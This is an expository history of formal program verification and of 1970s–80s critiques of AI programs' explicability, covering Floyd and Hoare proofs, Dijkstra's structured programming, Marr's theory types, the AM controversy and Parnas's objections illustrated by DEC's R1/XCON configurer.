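# Formal verification of AI software and the demand for explicable program structure

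## What do specification, proof and program structure mean?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine checking the proof, that a computer program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Computer scientists worked out its basic methods in the 1960s, when artificial intelligence (AI) was still a young field. Most AI researchers instead developed programs by trying an idea on some examples, looking at what went wrong and changing the program. From the 1970s, critics inside and outside AI complained that nobody could explain why the resulting programs worked or prove that they would not fail. People have often confused these two complaints, one about understanding and the other about proof. The terms for distinguishing them come mostly from work on ordinary software.

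### Specifications and tests

A specification states precisely what a program must or must not do, and is separate from the program itself. For a sorting program, it might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. It does not prescribe how the program sorts them. John McCarthy, who invented the programming language LISP, made this distinction in a 1962 paper, *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*. He wrote that a problem consists of the criterion for accepting a solution, and that one can understand a problem completely without having any method of solving it.

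Verification means checking that a program agrees with its specification, while validation means checking that the specification and the finished system meet the actual need. A payroll program that deducts tax at exactly the rate in its specification can pass verification even if the specification gives last year's rate. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a survey for NASA, lists two ways for a proof to mislead. The proof may contain a mistake, or it may be sound but irrelevant because the specification does not reflect what users require. Machine checking helps only with mistakes in the proof.

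*Mathematical Theory of Computation and Program Verification* (1975), a Stanford text, contrasts a program that solves linear equations, which can be fully specified by a mathematical relation between input and output, with one that operates an anti-missile system. Whether the missile program works depends on how radars and missiles behave and on whether the aerodynamics it uses is right. A proof can assume these things but cannot establish them.

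Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. It detects failures, which are departures from the required behaviour. A fault is the defect in the program that causes a failure under certain conditions, and it goes undetected if no test creates those conditions. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a machine at Dijkstra's university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

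The claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is too strong if taken literally. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, one can prove a function with a finite set of inputs correct by trying every one, but the set is seldom small enough. The faults that remain after testing can also take a very long time to appear. Rushby cites data from large IBM systems in which a third of the faults had a mean time to failure of over 5,000 years. Such faults hardly matter for many purposes, but that judgment needs to be justified for a flight control system on which lives depend.

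The more components a program has, the less likely it is to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability p, Dijkstra estimated the chance that the whole program is correct at about p<sup>N</sup>. For a program with 100 components, each with a 99 per cent chance of being correct, that is about 37 per cent.

### Proving a program correct

In 1962, McCarthy proposed giving up debugging almost entirely. Instead, the programmer would prove that the program meets its specification, and a second program would check the proof. He knew that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no theory can prove every true statement about programs, but he expected the unprovable statements to be sweeping ones of little practical concern. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, McCarthy (1985) again argued for proof, comparing trying a program on examples to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers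 into it.

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, starts the history of step-by-step reasoning about programs with a 1949 paper by Alan Turing on checking a large routine, but the method that caught on came from Robert Floyd. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, represented a program as a flowchart and attached a proposition to each arrow, such as "here S is the sum of the first i − 1 numbers". For each box, one proves a verification condition, which states that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out will be true as well. If every condition is proved, then by induction on the number of steps, every proposition holds whenever the program reaches it, however long the run, so a finite number of local checks covers infinitely many possible runs.

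Two years later Tony Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation with three parts, P {Q} R. It means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes. (Later writers usually put the braces round P and R instead.) A one-line example is

x ≥ 0 {x := x + 1} x ≥ 1

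where ":=" means "give the variable on the left this new value". Hoare's axiom for assignment works backwards. Take the postcondition, x ≥ 1, and replace x by the expression on the right of the assignment. The result, x + 1 ≥ 1, is what must hold beforehand, and for whole numbers or any others it is the same as x ≥ 0. Nobody has had to run anything.

Loops are harder, because the text does not fix how many times they go round. Here the proof needs an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it always holds at the end of a step. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables non-negative integers:

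```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

With x = 17 and y = 5 the pair (r, q) goes through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and the loop stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2. The invariant is x = r + y × q, and the proof for all inputs goes like this:

1. Before the loop, r = x and q = 0, so the invariant amounts to x = x + y × 0, which is true.
2. One pass lowers r by y and raises q by 1. Since (r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q, the right-hand side does not change, and the invariant survives.
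3. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, that is, when r < y. The invariant still holds. So x = r + y × q with r smaller than y, which is what "quotient and remainder" means.

This proof does not require y to be greater than zero. If y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, but the theorem is still true because Hoare's notation covers only runs that finish. Floyd had already shown how to prove that a program finishes, by finding a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever. Here r is such a quantity if y > 0, so that condition belongs in the specification.

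The formal version of the argument takes twelve lines for a two-line program, and Hoare called it "excessively tedious". He thought proving programs would be difficult even for highly skilled programmers and might work only for quite simple designs. Floyd had suggested that a machine do part of the work. The programmer would tag the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the remaining tags and attempt the proof. Modern tools divide the work in much the same way. Filliâtre's *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)* gives one of Floyd's loops in the language of the verification tool Why3, with four annotations: a precondition, a postcondition, an invariant and a decreasing quantity.

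### Writing programs that can be proved

Edsger Dijkstra instead took the tedium of proving arbitrary programs correct as a reason to write programs that are easier to prove. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he asked which kinds of program permit a proof "without undue labour", even when they grow large, rather than how to prove a given program correct.

His answer was to control the order of execution with a few forms: sequences, choices, loops and procedure calls. He excluded the "go to" statement, which lets a program jump to any labelled point. A choice or a loop then has one entrance and one exit, so a reader who knows its net effect can treat it as a single action and ignore what is inside. Each form also has its own method of reasoning. A reader can check sequences and choices by going through the cases, and loops by induction, as in the division example.

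Dijkstra calculated how many steps a reader saves by reasoning about each part of a program separately. Suppose a program consists of N successive choices of the form "if B then do this, else do that". A reader who works out the effect of each choice separately needs two steps per choice, plus N steps to combine the results, for a total of 3N. A reader who follows every possible path through the program must trace 2<sup>N</sup> paths of N steps each. For N = 20, the first method takes 60 steps and the second about 21 million. The first method is possible because each choice has a net effect that the reader can state.

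Dijkstra also wanted programmers to consider the proof before writing the program. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he argued that proof and program should "grow hand in hand". The programmer should first ask what a convincing proof would look like and then write a program that fits it, because leaving the proof until afterwards only adds to the burden. *Correct by construction* (2018) quotes a 1971 paper in which he claimed that producing a program and its proof together would take less effort than programming alone.

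Dijkstra admitted that he had tried his methods only on fairly small programs and had no experimental evidence for large ones. In 1972 he predicted that before the decade was out programmers would build the most demanding systems of the day at a few per cent of their 1972 cost and virtually free of bugs. That looks badly optimistic beside Rushby's 1988 estimate that maintenance might take as much as 60 per cent of software budgets. But the underlying point, that how far one can establish a program's correctness depends on its internal structure and not only on its outward behaviour, does not depend on the prediction. An explicable structure is one that lets a reader say what each part does and why the whole gives its results. The opposite extreme is an ad hoc program, to which somebody has added pieces until the examples work.

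### Search, rules and the inference engine

AI programs of the period did not fit this scheme well. Chess has an exact test for success, checkmate, but no one had a practical procedure for producing winning moves. Chess programs therefore searched through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions by rough measures such as the value of the remaining pieces, and picked the move that scored best. Such a measure is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often helps but carries no guarantee. One can prove that such a program plays only legal moves, but people found out whether those moves were good by watching it play.

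Expert systems, which apply recorded human expertise in a narrow field, became the most prominent application in the 1970s and 1980s. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, is the standard example. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine, and lists understandability among the design aims. Expert systems usually store knowledge as if-then rules, such as "if the engine turns over but will not start, suspect the fuel supply." Together, these rules are called the rule base. The inference engine is the program that selects rules and applies them to the case at hand.

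The attraction of this arrangement is easiest to see in a toy example from Rushby, who compares two ways of converting temperatures. A conventional program contains a procedure:

```
if direction = f-to-c then c := (f − 32) * 5/9
else f := c * 9/5 + 32
```

A knowledge-based program for converting temperatures contains only the declaration C = (F − 32) × 5/9 and a general reasoning component that can solve for whichever quantity is missing. A procedure that converts in both directions contains the same fact twice, because the programmer has rearranged the formula by hand. If the programmer makes a mistake in one branch, the two conversions will disagree. The declaration contains the fact only once, and anyone who knows the subject can check it without following the program's steps.

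The declaration does not specify how the answer is computed. This hardly matters in the example, because the equation has one solution, but it matters a good deal in a system with several hundred rules. Often more than one rule applies, and the inference engine must choose between them using a conflict-resolution strategy. Rushby warns that the choice may be sensitive to small variations in the form of the input, or even to irrelevant material in the knowledge base, so that very similar inputs produce very different outputs. A doctor could therefore agree with every rule in such a system and still be unable to predict its advice.

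### Understanding without proof, and proof without understanding

Being able to read a program and having a proof about it are thus separate, and neither guarantees the other. Most programs that people understand have no proof; an experienced programmer reads a short loop and sees how it works. Relying on such understanding is often reasonable, but even experts can be wrong. Rushby reports that an attempt to verify by machine a well-known algorithm for synchronising clocks revealed major flaws in its published journal proof.

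A design can also be verified without anyone understanding its structure. A circuit that multiplies two eight-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a computer can quickly test them all. The result is as conclusive as any proof, even if the wiring is incomprehensible. The same can be true of larger verifications. Rushby notes that many verification systems turn a program into a large number of lengthy formulas that deprive the user of intuition about what the program does. A theorem prover may then prove every formula without anyone understanding the program better.

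The founders of the field hoped that programs could be both proved and understood. Hoare thought that a proof would probably help to explain "not only what is happening but why", and Dijkstra intended structured programs to be provable because they were intelligible. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, three computer scientists who attacked program verification in the 1970s, doubted this. They pictured a programmer who feeds in 300 lines, comes back hours later and finds a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". Rushby called this a parody. In his experience a prover acts more like an obstinately sceptical colleague, and his confidence in the repaired clock proof owed as much to what he had learned while working with the prover as to its final acceptance of the proof. Someone who sees only the result misses this benefit and learns that the program meets its specification,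 but not why.

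## Why did AI researchers say their own programs explained little?

In the 1970s and 1980s, several AI researchers complained in print that they had learned very little from their field's programs. They wanted to know what anyone had learned about language, vision or reasoning from a program that handled a few examples of each. They were seldom concerned with safety, and a proof that the program was correct would not have satisfied them.

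### Marr's two types of theory

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave the most exact version of the complaint. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977), he divided the solution of an information-processing problem into a theory of what the computation is and why it is the right one for the problem, and an algorithm for carrying it out.

His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. For N samples x<sub>0</sub> to x<sub>N−1</sub>, the strength of the signal at frequency k is

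X<sub>k</sub> = Σ x<sub>n</sub> e<sup>−2πikn/N</sup>, summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

For the four samples 1, 0, −1, 0, the formula gives 0, 2, 0, 2 at k = 0, 1, 2, 3. The first 0 means that the signal has no constant part, and the second means that it has no part that flips sign at every sample. The value at k = 3 mirrors the one at k = 1, so the signal is a single wave that completes one cycle over the four samples.

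The theory of Fourier analysis holds however the transform is computed. Working it out term by term for 1,024 samples takes about a million multiplications. The Fast Fourier Transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, reuses intermediate results and needs roughly ten thousand operations. Optical equipment can produce the same transform in parallel with coherent light. The choice of method depends on the hardware. Marr noted that a later, even faster algorithm had revealed nothing new about Fourier analysis itself. He argued that once somebody has found the theory of a problem, nobody has to find it again, and that in this respect a result in AI can be as lasting as one in mathematics.

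Marr's theory closely resembles a specification, but he wanted it to do more than define a problem. For McCarthy, a test for accepting solutions was enough to define a problem. Marr thought that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but barely begins to characterise the computation a player must do. *Levels of theory*, Derek Partridge's introduction to Marr's paper in a 1990 collection, compares Marr with Hoare and Dijkstra because all three would have restricted AI research at first to manageable problems. Their positions are similar, but Marr's paper cites neither Hoare nor Dijkstra.

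Marr said that a problem has a Type 1 theory when it divides cleanly into theory and algorithm. He saw no reason why every problem should. Some are solved only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and he called these Type 2. His candidate was protein folding. A long chain of amino acids moves about in a fluid, and at any moment only a few of the possible interactions between its parts matter, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, so it will fail if most of them become crucial at one stage or another. The most promising work of the time simulated the chain in detail until it settled.

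Marr judged that most AI programs up to then amounted to Type 2 theories, and nobody could tell whether they had to. A large program's "mound of small administrative decisions" may hide a simple theory that its programmer has missed, and failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. A Type 2 program therefore has to perform well, since working may be its only virtue. Marr reviewed some of the best-known programs of the previous decade, including Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which followed English instructions about toy blocks in a simulated world. He found them either too simple to be interesting as Type 1 theories or too poor in performance to take seriously as Type 2.

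Marr applied the same doubts to his own work. The psychologist Béla Julesz had proposed a clean Type 1 theory, that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in first-order or second-order statistics, roughly the brightness of single points and the relations between pairs of points. But Julesz himself found textures that differ in their second-order statistics and still look the same. Marr's replacement relied on a collection of processes for grouping small features of an image, with messy details and seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical and horizontal arrangements. He conceded it was less attractive but thought it might be the only theory there was. He suspected English grammar might be similar.

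A program with no short, general explanation of why it works may be poorly understood, or it may be a fair description of a messy subject, which Marr called a Type 2 theory. An ad hoc program and a good Type 2 theory can be hard to tell apart. Marr advised working first on problems that probably had Type 1 solutions, which do have such an explanation.

### Misleading names and missing results

Marr thanked another MIT researcher, Drew McDermott, for conversations behind the paper. A year earlier, McDermott (1976) had humorously attacked his colleagues' working habits in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. His best-known target was what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer writes a loop that matches patterns in sentences and labels it UNDERSTAND. The computer would run the loop the same way under any other name, but the label leads readers, and often the programmer, to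 think that the program understands something. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether one could still persuade anybody that it did part of the work of understanding.

Readers of any well-organised program rely on the names of its parts and on being able to ignore what is inside them. If a part does less than its name suggests, the program can seem perfectly clear to someone who has misunderstood it.

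McDermott also objected to papers that describe an ambitious system at length and then mention that only a preliminary version exists. Readers cannot tell which claims rest on a running program. Worse, other researchers may assume the problem is solved and leave it alone. He wanted people to report on the version that ran, including where it broke down and why. He thought a few carefully documented failures would help the field more than another grand design. McDermott finished by saying that most people in AI were responsible and did good work despite the pitfalls, and that other fields would probably look as bad on inspection.

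### Weizenbaum on programs that no one understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's own sentences into questions. By 1976 he regarded it as mimicry that explained nothing, and Marr agreed. Weizenbaum argued in a chapter on incomprehensible programs in his book of that year, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, that some programs rest on a theory, and anyone who knows the theory can understand them. He wrote that most large programs have no such basis, because their programmers build them from rules of thumb that seem to work in the circumstances they foresee, and add more pieces as new circumstances turn up.

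He compared such a program to a network of law courts. Each subroutine weighs evidence from others and passes on a verdict, sometimes about which court has jurisdiction. A programmer may know every court's rules and still be unable to predict a case's path. Weizenbaum concluded that people would act on decisions whose basis nobody knew, so nobody could take responsibility for them. He also concluded that the systems would become nearly impossible to change. Any large alteration might break them in ways nobody could repair, so programmers would only ever add to them.

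Weizenbaum was writing about large computer systems in general, including military and government ones, and he came closer than the other critics to a complaint about safety. Some evidence suggests that AI laboratories had experienced the problem themselves. *Understanding LISP Programs: Towards a Programmer's Apprentice*, a 1974 MIT working paper, noted that SHRDLU had parts that only experts should touch. The paper proposed an assistant program that would record the purpose of each piece of a program.

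### AM, the program that rediscovered numbers

These complaints are mostly general, but critics examined one program in detail: Douglas Lenat's AM, which was among the most admired of its time. Lenat described it in his 1976 Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM: An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search*. AM proposed new mathematical concepts instead of proving theorems. It started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics. Each concept was a record with some 25 slots for examples, definitions, generalisations and so on, most of them empty. An agenda listed possible tasks, with reasons for each. AM repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and used the heuristics to carry it out, which usually added more tasks.

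Lenat gave AM no concept of number. It reached numbers, and then primes, in roughly these steps:

1. AM looked for examples of equality and found that few of the pairs it tried were equal. One heuristic said that if a test fails about ten times as often as it succeeds, a weaker version may be more interesting. Weakening equality produced a test for having the same length.
2. A procedure called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal. It replaced every element by the symbol T, so that (a b c) and (x y z) both became (T T T).
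3. AM restricted its existing operations to these rows of Ts and obtained arithmetical operations, including addition and multiplication.
4. Another heuristic recommended looking at the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication gives factors.
5. A further heuristic picked out the extreme cases. Numbers with as few factors as possible are the primes.

AM went on to conjecture that every number factors into primes in only one way. It also proposed the idea of numbers with unusually many factors. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these decades before, but they were new to Lenat. Lenat acknowledged that AM proved nothing and, on its own, found no mathematics new to humanity. In his experiments, AM kept working when he changed various settings, and it was almost as productive when he added concepts from plane geometry.

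Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems: From AM to CYRANO*, partly rebuilt the program and made the second step look less impressive. CANONIZE ran only once, to get to numbers, and could not have done much more because it recognised only a few simple ways in which lists can differ. It produced a class of objects called "BAGS-OF-Ts", which Lenat renamed "Numbers". The name had some basis, since joining two rows of Ts adds their lengths. But nothing in the program linked (T T T) with other collections of three things, and Lenat supplied that link when he chose the name. This is close to what McDermott meant by a wishful mnemonic, although Haase does not use the term.

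Haase also credits AM's discovery of the primes to a different heuristic from the one Lenat used to illustrate the idea. In Haase's version, AM found that some factorisations, though not most, were pairs, made them a new concept, and then checked which numbers had them. Lenat may have meant his version only as a plausible route. Still, it is odd that readers have two accounts of the program's most famous result.

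### The dispute with Ritchie and Hanna

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, argued that AM performed impressively but its techniques were obscure, and that a field cannot build on such work. They described an older style of research, which McCarthy had called "look-ma-no-hands", in which somebody writes a large program, gets one or two striking printouts and publishes the fact. By the 1980s authors usually added a statement of the principles behind the program. Ritchie and Hanna thought this could make matters worse, because the stated theory might not correspond to the program, and the program's success would then make the theory seem better supported than it was.

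They tested AM by checking the thesis's general account of the program against the detailed rules in its appendices. The general account is simple and uniform: concepts, slots, an agenda and separate heuristics. The detailed rules did not fit it well. The researchers had to guess how the program handled the rules that suggest new tasks, though Lenat later said they had guessed correctly. Some rules had conditions that depended on what other rules had already tried, and the description of the control mechanism did not explain how a rule could get this information. Other rules relied on code that Lenat called hacks and did not describe.

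Lenat could answer most of his critics' specific questions. He kept the suggestion rules in one long list, and the program ran them all when nothing on the agenda scored well enough. It went through the relevant rules twice and recorded what each had done, which explained the odd conditions. He had also merged rules that worked together, so the code contained about 150 rules, some very large, while the appendix listed more than 240. He maintained that the control mechanism was as simple as the thesis claimed, but that he had described the rules in too little detail. He agreed with his critics' general point about how to report research, though he wished they had chosen someone else's program to criticize.

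Lenat's admission about the rules is the damaging one, because his thesis had suggested that a few hundred heuristics could guide the invention of worthwhile concepts, and readers cannot judge this when the heuristics are described too thinly. The dispute undermined his explanation of AM's results, but it does not mean that the results were faked. The program ran, and Lenat published traces of its runs.

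Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, replied in the same issue of the journal with a new explanation. AM stored its concepts as short programs in LISP and made new concepts by making small changes to these programs. LISP has mathematical roots, so a small change to a short LISP program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. The step from equality to length shows how. A test for whether two lists are equal can be written like this:

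```
equal(x, y):
    if x and y are both empty, answer yes
    if only one of them is empty, answer no
    otherwise answer yes if first(x) = first(y)
                    and equal(rest(x), rest(y))
```

If the comparison of first elements is deleted, the last line only compares the rest of each list. The function then removes one element at a time from both lists and returns true if they run out together, so it tests whether the lists have equal length. In a language less suited to mathematics, a random deletion would usually produce nonsense.

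This is a better explanation than the one in the thesis because it accounts for both AM's success and the difficulty of repeating it elsewhere. Heuristics do not have such short LISP definitions, so small changes to them seldom produced good new heuristics. In *EURISKO*, a paper on the successor program of that name, Lenat had already reported that AM apparently failed in the end because it could not discover powerful new heuristics.

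But an explanation that fits the facts afterwards still needs a test. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, counted three successive explanations of AM's success: the heuristics, then the match between LISP and mathematics, and finally, in a 1987 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, the need for a huge stock of common-sense knowledge. Nobody had tested any of them rigorously. Dietterich proposed a fourth, which contradicted the others. Perhaps AM's ways of combining concepts generated so many interesting ones that almost any search would have found some, even without clever guidance. He had a little evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had written a set of operators that reached addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force, without altering the internal definitions of the starting concepts.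 AM also kept working when Lenat changed its settings, which fits this idea at least as well as the original one. Dietterich called AM a success of AI but a methodological failure, because more than ten years later people still did not know why it had worked.

### Rebuilding a program from stated principles

Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh thought that AM's problems were common. His paper *What Kind of Field Is AI?* (1990) listed symptoms of what he called a methodological malaise. Citing McDermott, he said that programs were fragile. They typically ran on the example in the thesis, but on other examples they simulated "total aphasia or death", a phrase Bundy took from Daniel Bobrow and colleagues. He also said that published accounts were poor and that few projects continued earlier ones. A paper about an expert system for diagnosing bee diseases, for example, might discuss the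 diseases at length and then say only that the author had built a rule-based system. When Bundy chaired the programme of a major AI conference, referees disagreed over acceptance for more than half of the papers.

Bundy wanted researchers to treat programming by trial and error as the first stage of their work. Suppose somebody builds a program to invent Chinese recipes, tinkering until the results look good. It must contain a routine that matches the available ingredients against known recipes, and that routine will probably be ad hoc and useful only for cooking. The next stage, which Bundy called rational reconstruction, is to find the routine, work out what it does in general, and write a new algorithm that does the same thing more robustly. The later stages are to specify what the algorithm should do, prove that it meets the specification, measure how much time and space it needs, and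 try it on new subjects. Any weaknesses that turn up suggest what to explore next. Bundy complained that researchers seldom went beyond the first stage.

In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved intelligence-test puzzles of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Bundy (1979), in *Evans's Geometric Analogy Program*, rewrote it in the logic-based language Prolog. The top level of the rewritten program fits on a page. It finds the objects in A and B and the relations between them, matches similar objects, and notes what it must remove and add to turn A into B. It then makes a rule from these changes, applies the rule to C, and picks the answer that fits the result. A reader can follow the method at that level before looking at the details.

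Reconstruction connects the demand for understanding with the demand for proof. Proving a routine correct requires a general statement of what it should do, and writing that statement requires understanding the routine well enough to separate it from the program around it. But reconstruction assumes that there is something simple to extract. If the program's subject has only a Type 2 theory, in Marr's sense, the reconstruction may leave out the details that the original program needed to work.

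### The case for exploring first

None of the main critics thought that AI could have started with theories. Marr wrote that for hard problems such as understanding stories, people knew too little even to ask the right questions, so exploratory programs were a necessary stage. He thought the early ones had taught mostly negative lessons, for example that "the first 20 obvious ideas about how intelligence might work" were too simple or wrong. It is hard to see how anyone would have learned that by thinking alone. There were positive lessons too. MACSYMA, a successful algebra program, grew out of programs like James Slagle's early one for symbolic integration. Marr objected to people overrating exploratory programs, not to writing them. McDermott likewise said that pursuing weird ideas was the only way to make progress.

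Partridge and Yorick Wilks later defended exploratory programming as a legitimate method of developing software. AM gives their view some support, because nobody had asked how the choice of programming language affects mathematical discovery until AM made discoveries and then stopped.

It also shows how easily the later stages fail to happen. Ritchie (1991) observed in *Learning from AM* that very little work besides Lenat's own had built on AM, and that others had found its behaviour difficult to replicate or extend. For decades outsiders could not easily consult the code either, because Lenat's files sat behind a password in an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory until after his death in 2023, according to the web page *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Enthusiasts then found both programs there, and one enthusiast got EURISKO running again with almost no changes.

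## Should AI be held to the standards of software engineering?

Critics inside AI mostly wanted better theories, while software engineers worried about whether anyone could rely on the programs. This became a practical question in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The office in charge of it, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, was considering AI for the battle-management software. David Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, sat on the panel that advised the office on computing. In June 1985 he resigned and enclosed eight short essays with his letter.

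Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the proposed missile defense system. Its programmers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys would look like. They could not test the software under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before they could correct any mistakes. These arguments apply to any software, but in one of the paper's essays Parnas answers people who hoped that AI would help.

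### Parnas on rules of thumb

Parnas thought that people used "AI" to mean two things, which he called AI-1 and AI-2. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is a set of techniques in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and encode the answers in a program. A speech recogniser based on probability theory is AI-1 but not AI-2, while a program that uses heuristics for a job with a known algorithm is only AI-2.

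Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1, but it applied ordinary scientific methods to particular problems, and he could find no general technique to borrow. He called AI-2 dangerous. The rules people report turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers then add a rule whenever they find a case that the old rules miss, and usually end up with a program "whose behavior is poorly understood and hard to predict". Parnas trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional ones. For missile defence there might be no experts to ask, since he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

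Another of the essays helps explain why adding rules one at a time causes trouble. In traditional engineering, small changes in the input to a device usually cause small changes in its output, so an engineer can use a few tests to judge the cases in between. This is not true of software. In an invented example, a program that decides where to put disk drives has the rule "put a drive in the first cabinet with room". After a complaint, somebody adds "put a heavy drive at the bottom of a new cabinet". The inference engine prefers the more specific rule, so the repair works. Later somebody else adds an even more specific rule, for heavy drives that share a cable with another drive, and it may put a heavy drive back at the top. Each rule looks sensible, but whoever adds one needs to know which of the others it will override.

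Rushby quoted Parnas's complaint at the start of his NASA survey and adopted the labels AI-1 and AI-2. By then Parnas had widened his criticism from missile defence to engineering in general. In *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he called many of AI's celebrated techniques ad hoc, "cut and try" methods that would not lead to trustworthy products. He also claimed that conventional analysis could solve many of the problems people were applying them to. Parnas had himself chosen a real case against which this claim can be checked.

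### R1 and the VAX computers

Parnas complained that every discussion of expert systems cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers. This was R1, which its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), called XCON. Customers could choose from about 400 components for one VAX model, so most orders were one of a kind. Somebody had to check each order, add any missing parts and work out how some 90 components fitted together. DEC had tried several times to write a program for this job and failed. John McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), describes how he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University then did it with rules. (He is not the Drew McDermott who wrote about wishful mnemonics.)

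Roughly, one rule makes the program check next for panel space if it is placing modules, has picked a terminal interface and has found a board with enough free slots for it. The first version had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott showed its output to DEC's experts. When they found a mistake, he asked what the program should have done and wrote several new rules. After five months there were 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic task.

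Parnas objected to this process, but it is hard to see how McDermott could have avoided it. The experts seemed to remember many of the special cases only when they saw the program get one wrong.

In October and November 1979 DEC tested R1 on 50 orders, in five rounds of ten. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, which McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected between rounds. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that DEC's human configurers did not normally work out. The experts were impressed and recommended that DEC start using the program.

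A year later, according to Rushby, a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and modifying 40 to 50 per cent of them. Rushby blames the test, in which DEC used ten orders per round instead of the planned 50 and took the latest ones to arrive. Many were trivial, and nobody looked for difficult orders that might make the program fail. McDermott admitted that R1 had still been "a very inexperienced configurer".

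However, the 40 to 50 per cent is not an error rate. DEC's experts disagreed about how to configure an order, so some of the changes may have been a matter of preference. McDermott's figures allow a rough estimate of the errors. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in entering the order, and complaints about correct configurations. Without the entry errors and mistaken complaints, three fifths of the reports remain, or about 24 per cent of orders. The acceptance test had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24 per cent if no order contained more than one. Correcting those 12 mistakes therefore seems to have done little to reduce errors in later orders, although these were more complicated on average.

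One of the worst surprises came from R1's ability to add missing components to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. DEC had wanted R1 partly for this ability, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained about it. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it could not use a layout that included parts nobody had ordered. R1 was doing what its designers intended, so a proof of this would not have revealed the problem. McDermott changed the program to configure incomplete orders twice, with and without the missing parts.

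### The maintenance nightmare

Parnas had read a paper, which he did not name, reporting that R1 was poorly understood, badly structured and hard to change, and had become a "maintenance nightmare". *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), the best-known study of the problem, appeared two years after his essays. It reported that the program had grown to 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that it was increasingly hard to change. DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME, to make it easier to maintain.

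In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting R1 in a newer version of its language, reducing it from 750 rules to 500 even though they added some abilities. They removed about 100 unnecessary rules that tested whether the program had reached a goal, and another 150 by simplifying the program and merging overlapping rules. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable in such a field but likely to make a program convoluted, and that R1 would probably need rewriting more than once; by December it had grown to 850 rules.

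But R1 could have been well built and still had half its rules change every year, because DEC kept bringing out new components and any program that configured its computers would have needed constant changes. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an account from inside DEC, says that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system because an out-of-date one quickly becomes useless. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain R1 themselves.

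The program was useful despite these difficulties. When Polit wrote, R1 was configuring the orders for all VAX-11 computers built in the United States. Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* credits it with processing 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and savings of $25 million a year, but gives no source for these figures. Soloway and colleagues also considered its performance satisfactory.

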